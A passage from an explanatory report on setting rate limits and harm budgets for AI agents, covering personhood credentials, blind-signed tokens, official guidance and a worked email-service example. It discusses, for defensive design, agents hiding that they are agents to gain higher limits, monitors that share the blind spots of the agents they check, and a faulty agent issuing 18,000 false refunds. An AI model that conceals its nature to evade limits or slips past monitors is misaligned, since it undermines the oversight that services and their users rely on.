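These are worst cases, since the shop could cancel unspent gift cards and most of the 400 unchecked refunds would be honest. The order of the list is still useful, because without it the shop would probably have started with the supervisor, who was the one complaining. Removing the gift card permission eliminates the largest risk and costs almost nothing. The small refunds need a limit on their total, based on the loss the shop can accept.

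Finally, the shop assigns each assumption an owner. For the fraud check, the owner is the head of payments, who records that nearly all checks should finish within five seconds. Every hour, software counts the checks that missed this limit, and if they exceed 1%, it holds unchecked refunds until their checks are complete. The owner reviews the assumption every January, or earlier if the shop changes the agent's model.

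### What official guidance covers

The joint guidance that CISA (2026) and its partners released on May 1 acknowledges that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. It is strongest on permissions and identities. It warns against keys that several agents share, access that a company reviews only once, and detection tools tuned to normal behavior. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the refund desk's work might not qualify.

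IMDA gives more attention to the people who supervise agents. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, short, clear approval requests, and regular audits of whether the approvals work. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a May update added practices and case studies on automation bias, multi-agent systems and agents from other companies. IMDA also recognizes that login systems are usually built on the assumption that each user is a unique individual, which causes problems when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents.

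The assumption that errors are independent needs more care. IMDA suggests that agents could monitor other agents, but the monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they check. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behavior, such as a delivery route twice the median length. If every copy of an agent makes the same routing mistake, the median rises and the bad routes no longer look unusual.

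IMDA offers a partial substitute for fear of punishment by holding people and organizations accountable for their agents. An employee whose job is at risk has a reason to supervise an agent well, but that risk won't slow the agent down once it has started issuing refunds.

For specific attacks, IMDA refers readers to *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Modeling attacks helps with stolen credentials and planted instructions, but it can miss limits that agents exceed without any attack. NIST's login guidelines show how to record a limit together with the risk it's meant to control, though they aren't about agents.

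The joint guidance and IMDA's framework are mainly for organizations that build or deploy agents, so they leave out much of what matters to organizations that receive other people's agents, including the effort and expense of each attempt, the scarcity of outside accounts and the point at which applicants give up. Reid and colleagues go further by including the也 assumption that a human is on the other side of an interaction, which is becoming less reliable, but they focus on agents dealing with other agents. A town council could follow all the advice about deploying agents safely, or deploy none, and still receive 10,000 agent-written letters about a building plan.

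## How should limits be reset for agents?

Changing the numbers after an audit isn't enough. If the invented shop raises its limit of 60 requests a minute, it lets more copying programs through, and if it lowers the limit, it blocks more customers. Neither change stops someone who uses 500 accounts.

The designer should therefore choose the number last, after deciding whose actions to add together, how much each action counts, whether people and agents share a limit, and what happens when a person or agent reaches it.

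### Counting the principal

A per-account limit restrains people only while opening more accounts is a hassle. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets where agents sell services, points out that when identities are easy to create, one party can also abandon any agent with a bad reputation. A per-principal limit applies to the combined activity of all the agents acting for one person or company, so starting another agent doesn't raise it.

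Within a company, totaling the actions of every agent with the same owner is mostly a matter of record-keeping. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that allow this by binding each agent to a human or organizational owner. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a person also sign a statement of what the agent may do, much like a payment mandate.

A public website has much less information about the agents that visit it. An individual proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, notes that the records of an agent's authority usually begin with a key or an account. No standard element yet establishes that a verified person is behind that key or account. Many agents also don't identify themselves as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documentation that 21 of 30 agents disclose this by default, and only seven published stable identifiers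 and network addresses that a site could check.

### Proving there is one person without saying who

A site could count people exactly by asking for passports, but few visitors would put up with that. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential that shows only that. Each issuer gives each person at most one credential.

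World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues something similar after scanning a person's iris. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, World's AgentKit software lets a verified person delegate their proof of being human to agents. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer at World's foundation argues that charging agents a fee can't ensure fair access to tickets, because agents that can pay can buy them all. World benefits from that argument, but the argument does apply to the ticket reseller who makes $30 a ticket.

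Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, would instead use the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. It would work like this:

1. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a valid state identity credential.
2. The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens, k, without seeing what they contain.
3. The person's browser, or an agent acting for them, spends one token to open a session at a site.
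4. The site checks the issuer's signature and makes sure that nobody has already used the token there.

The second step depends on a blind signature. In the common RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by n. To get a token m signed, the browser picks a random number r and sends m × r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives m^d × r. The browser then divides by r to get the signature, m^d.

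This example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, which are far too small for real use. For the token 5 and the random number 2, the browser calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ and returns its remainder after division by 33, which is 28. The browser divides 28 by its random number, 2, to get the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves the token, 5, as the remainder after division by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognize the token 5 or its signature 14 when a site receives them.

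Suppose the shop accepts one issuer that gives each person five tokens a day, and each token opens a 30-minute session at up to 60 pages a minute. Then

most pages per person per day = 5 × 30 × 60 = 9,000

Copying 50,000 prices would take six days instead of 14 hours. If the shop accepted tokens from three such issuers, one person could get tokens from all three and finish in two days.

Porcelli acknowledges weak points in this bound. Current wallet designs let a person hold several pseudonyms with one issuer and collect k tokens under each. People can also rent out their tokens. In Idena, an earlier system that verified people with simultaneous online tests, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts by May 2022. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where agents offered people a median of $25 for tasks that included credential fraud. A reseller who earns $120 from four tickets could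 afford that, but would need 500 willing people instead of 500 email addresses.

### Credentials with an adjustable balance

IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* describes a limitation of Privacy Pass, the existing standard for blind-signed tokens. A site can't tell whether ten tokens came from one client or ten. The issuer has to ration the tokens, and a site that detects abuse can't cancel an abuser's remaining ones. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes two newer designs that give sites more control.

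| Design | How it limits use | Requests in parallel? | Can a site cut someone off early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | One token per use, rationed by the issuer | Yes | No |
| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) | Up to N uses at each site | Yes | No |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) | A hidden balance that the site adjusts | No | Yes |

With ACT, the client proves that it has enough credits for a request without revealing its balance. The site then deducts the credits and returns an updated credential, or cuts the client off by returning nothing. A site could deduct one credit for reading a page and 50 for a suspicious login. But each request must finish before the next can start, so an agent that makes eleven calls at once would have to make them one by one. Cloudflare suggests combining the two designs.

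Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are building on this work, as The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reported in June 2026. Under the plan described in Mozilla's *PACT*, any organization that knows a user has something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, could act as an "anchor" and vouch for them. The site would learn that an anchor it trusts had vouched for the visitor, but not which one. An agent could carry its user's credential, and the user would remain accountable for what the agent did.

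The anchor has to suit what is at stake. If a $5 subscription counts as an anchor, the ticket reseller can buy 500 of them for $2,500 and still make $57,500. The same subscription might be enough to protect a news site from copying. Because a site can't see which anchor each newcomer used, it has to give them all the allowance that suits the weakest anchor it accepts.

### Counting harm instead of requests

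Some services no longer treat all requests alike. Shopify, which hosts online stores, limits several of its APIs by the calculated cost of a query. Crossref introduced limits by type of request for its database of scholarly publications because a few users were sending large numbers of complex requests from several addresses (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026).

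Those limits protect servers. A limit that protects people has to weight each action by the harm it could do:

budget used = (number of actions of type 1 × harm of each) + (number of type 2 × harm of each) + …

Reversible actions should get a lower weight, but how much lower depends on how likely someone is to notice a mistake in time to undo it. If a wrong deletion costs $1,000 and owners miss the undo window in 2% of cases, a deletion with an undo window counts as $20, plus the cost of restoring the data.

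Permissions rarely contain enough detail to weight an action by its harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of "email.send", which doesn't specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. The service therefore has to look at each message to know how much to deduct from the agent's limit. The weights will also be rough. An error of a factor of two seldom matters when one action is 250 times as harmful as another, but if somebody wrongly gives an action a weight of zero, the agent can repeat it without limit.

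### One limit or two?

Shopify sets no fixed per-minute request limit for real buyers, but it limits automated traffic, and anonymous bots get the strictest limits. Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* describes a change that lets operators qualify for higher limits by signing their requests. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made a similar change in spring 2026. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) explains that about 33% of requests to the foundation's APIs came from unidentified clients, and that clients that identify themselves would get higher limits.

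Both give agents a reason to declare themselves, but only compared with being caught undeclared. An agent that passes for a person may do better still. Suppose a site allows people 60 requests a minute and undeclared agents that it detects 5. If it detects a fraction q of them, an agent that hides gets on average

60 × (1 − q) + 5 × q

If declared agents get a limit of 20, agents gain by hiding unless the site detects more than 73% of those that hide. Raising the limit to 40 lowers that threshold to 36%. The site can therefore get more agents to declare themselves by giving them a higher limit, which may be easier than improving detection. Agents working in a customer's own browser are hard to detect, so a strict limit for declared agents will mostly restrict the honest ones.

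Declaring that a client is an agent also has to work in practice. In *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, a developer reports that three Shopify stores refused a correctly signed crawler running in a data center, and its software then gave up on the rest. From a home connection, the same crawler with the same key completed all 28 of its jobs. This is one person's account and the cause is unclear, but an operator with this experience would learn to change network addresses rather than sign requests.

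If a customer and the customer's agents share one allowance, there is little reason to hide that an agent is acting, because declaring it doesn't reduce the allowance. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes something similar, in which a logged-in agent inherits its user's subscription. Separate limits still make sense where agents make mistakes more often than people do, or where their mistakes take longer to notice.

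### What happens at the limit?

Refusing an agent's next action is the safest response when that action could do serious harm, but refusing harmless actions mainly produces retries. Slowing the agent down lets legitimate work continue and gives staff time to react. The agent that made 18,000 false refunds in 15 minutes would have made only about 115 in that time if the software had slowed it to one a minute after the first hundred.

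Asking a person works best when that person is the principal, who knows what the agent was supposed to do. Asking principals also spreads the work, since a service with 4,000 customers has at least 4,000 people to ask. They may still approve by reflex if they are asked too often.

Nordic APIs' *How AI Agents Are Changing API Rate Limit Approaches*, a trade article, recommends limits that adapt to each client's past use. These would suit an honest agent whose work is growing, but a patient attacker can raise them by gradually increasing its use. If a client may exceed the previous week's total by 10% each week, its allowance can grow 142-fold in a year. An adaptive limit therefore needs a fixed ceiling based on how much harm the client could do.

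### Approving a range of actions in advance

Some decisions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. For these, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, on AI in software security, proposes that a person approve an "action envelope" in advance, which defines the kinds of action the software may take on its own and their bounds. Each action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate, and people audit a sample afterward. Any action outside it needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the software may not take it.

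Ghanem distinguishes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully automatic, and assigns actions to them by five criteria: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Reversibility matters most. Software could block a suspicious address on its own if the block expires automatically, but a person should approve changes to login code, and should record a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation. Only people may change the envelope.

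Letting an agent take a listed set of reversible actions without approval would spare reviewers many of the prompts that wear them out. But reversible actions can add up to something irreversible, as when an agent reads one harmless file after another and ends up with a company's whole customer list. The limits therefore need to cap the agent's total activity as well as list the actions it may take.

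### An email service from start to finish

A hypothetical service sends email for 50,000 small companies. It limits each account to 500 messages an hour because hardly any employee sent more than that when it set the limit. About 4,000 of the companies now use agents.

The service first spends two weeks counting the messages each company's agents send across all of its accounts. In their busiest hour, 1% of the companies send more than 900 messages, nearly all of them replies to people who wrote first. From complaints, the service identifies 42 incidents, or three a day, in which an agent malfunctioned or someone hijacked it. Staff take an average of four hours to stop the agent after its first bad message.

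Staff then estimate harm from the cost of past incidents.

| Message | Harm if it is wrong | Most that $50 allows |
|---|---|---|
| To someone who has written before | $0.02 | 2,500 |
| To a new recipient | $0.25 | 200 |
| To a new recipient, with an attachment | $5.00 | 10 |

The managers decide that they can tolerate an average of $25 of harm an hour across the whole service. Three incidents a day, each lasting four hours, mean that half an incident is under way at any moment on average. So

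hourly budget per company = tolerable harm per hour / incidents under way = $25 / (3 × 4 / 24) = $50

A faulty agent can then do about $200 of harm before anyone stops it. Under the old limit, it could have sent 2,000 attachments to strangers from one account, causing $10,000 of harm. The same limit would have blocked a properly working agent's 501st reply. If staff could find and stop faulty agents within one hour, the service could raise the budget to $200 an hour without increasing the total harm.

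The $50 budget is approximate, because a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 57 incidents could have produced the 42 by chance. That range would put the budget between $37 and $69. The calculation also assumes that incidents are unrelated. If 1,000 companies' agents ran on one model and all failed together, they could do $50,000 of harm in an hour, so the service needs a cap on all agents combined and a kill switch.

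Agents can send email without approval while they are within the budget. The service holds each message to a new recipient for ten minutes so that the company can cancel it, since nobody can recall an email after it is sent. When the budget runs out, the service limits replies to one a minute and holds messages to new recipients until the budget refills or a person at the company approves them.

For another two weeks, the software records what the rule would have done but doesn't enforce it. The rule would have limited 120 companies. Of these, 36 had a real incident and 84 were honest, including 60 that were sending invoices to new customers. The service then lets a person at each company confirm a customer list, and the rule counts everyone on the list as a known recipient. When staff replay the records, the changed rule limits 24 honest companies and still catches 35 of the 36 incidents.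 Because staff designed the change using those records, they test it on two more weeks of records before enforcing the rule.

Without such a trial, a faulty limit can block real customers. In *Aggressive bot detection with 429 errors AJAX Cart API*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, the company acknowledges that a fault caused it to widely refuse requests from real customers who were using their shopping carts normally. It has fixed the fault, though some VPN users still run into the checks more often. A silent trial can't show how agents or attackers will adapt to a limit, because they have no reason to change their behavior until messages start to fail.

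Finally, the service schedules a review for three months later. It records the $25, the three incidents a day and the four hours next to the limit, so the next manager knows why it is $50.

### When the model changes

Three months may be too long, because a company can switch its agents to a new model overnight without telling the email service. The new model may send more messages, make different mistakes or hide them better. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

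A limit based on typical use, such as the 99th percentile, would rise if a new model wrote to three times as many strangers. The harm budget changes only when the risk changes. If the new model causes half as many incidents, the service can double the budget to $100. If its mistakes are harder to spot and last eight hours, the budget has to fall to $25. A weekly count of incidents is enough to notice a large change, since a week that normally has 21 would almost never have 42 by chance.

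The checks need new measurements too. Ghanem proposes a ratio that a company should recalculate whenever the agent or its reviewer changes model:

ρ = reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors / its miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases. For Anthropic's AI reviewer, the ratio was about three, though its real and artificial errors weren't closely comparable.

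### What exists so far

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Higher limits for automated clients that identify themselves | In use at Shopify and Wikimedia |
| Limits by cost or type of request | In use at Shopify and Crossref |
| Blind-signed tokens | In use at Apple and Cloudflare, to vouch for devices or solved puzzles |
| Personhood credentials that agents can carry | World's AgentKit launched in beta |
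| Credentials with a hidden balance | Measured in the laboratory and shown in a demonstration with three credits |
| PACT | Early drafts |
| Tokens based on EU wallets | On paper |
| Ghanem's action envelope | The full framework is on paper, though some products already let agents take reversible actions unasked |

The parts in use mostly protect servers from heavy traffic. None of these deployments shows how well a per-person harm budget would work on the open web.

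### Privacy, power and people left out

The most common objection to counting principals is that it would end anonymous use of the web. Blind signatures address much of this concern, because a site never learns who the visitor is. But Porcelli identifies several remaining leaks. The issuer sees when each pseudonym collects tokens, and a state that runs an issuer or obtains its records can work out who holds them. Network addresses still link a person's visits unless they use an anonymity network such as Tor, and a token from a national issuer reveals a country. According to IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), anonymity also prevents sites from keeping lists of banned clients or auditing a bot's behavior, although they can still set individual rate limits. Losing those controls is a bigger problem for a bank than for a news site.

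Issuers could also gain a great deal of power, because a token that begins as a way to skip a puzzle can become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. As more people get tokens, not having one becomes more suspicious. Suppose a site has 1,000 honest visitors and 100 harmful ones without tokens. If 10% of the honest visitors have tokens, 10% of the visitors without one are harmful. If 95% have them, the figure is 67%, and the site has good reason to turn away everyone without a token, including 50 honest people.

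Mozilla replies that each site would choose who manages its limits, and those managers would choose which anchors to trust, so nobody would depend on a single company. It concedes that managers serving many sites could still concentrate power. In Porcelli's design, the state could stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identity credential, and nobody has settled who would keep the list of trusted issuers. Accepting several unrelated issuers reduces these risks but lets one person collect several allowances.

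Some people couldn't get a credential at all. The EU wallet excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but proof of personhood requires a visit to one of its iris scanners, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

For people who rely on automation because of a disability, a limit per principal should work better than a bot check. Someone who can't use a mouse could have an agent fill in a form under their own allowance without explaining why. But the allowance might be too small if it is based on ordinary clicking and their software opens every page twice. Sites would need to offer a larger allowance on request, without asking for medical proof, so that people still don't have to explain their disability. Mozilla's fallback for people without an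 anchor is today's puzzles and logins, which disabled users may be unable to complete.

For small sites, administration is a bigger problem than computing. Cloudflare measured that a server takes about 1.8 milliseconds to check an ACT credential, so a site with ten requests a second would use under 2% of one processor core. But the current versions of ARC and ACT require the issuer and the site to share a secret key, which pushes small sites toward large providers. Volunteers also have to adapt to other organizations' limits. In *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, users of a volunteer-run data tool describe how the tool moved its traffic to Wikimedia's own hosting, which the new limits exempt. A club with a booking form could cap each member at two open bookings and let members cancel by email, without using credentials or harm weights.
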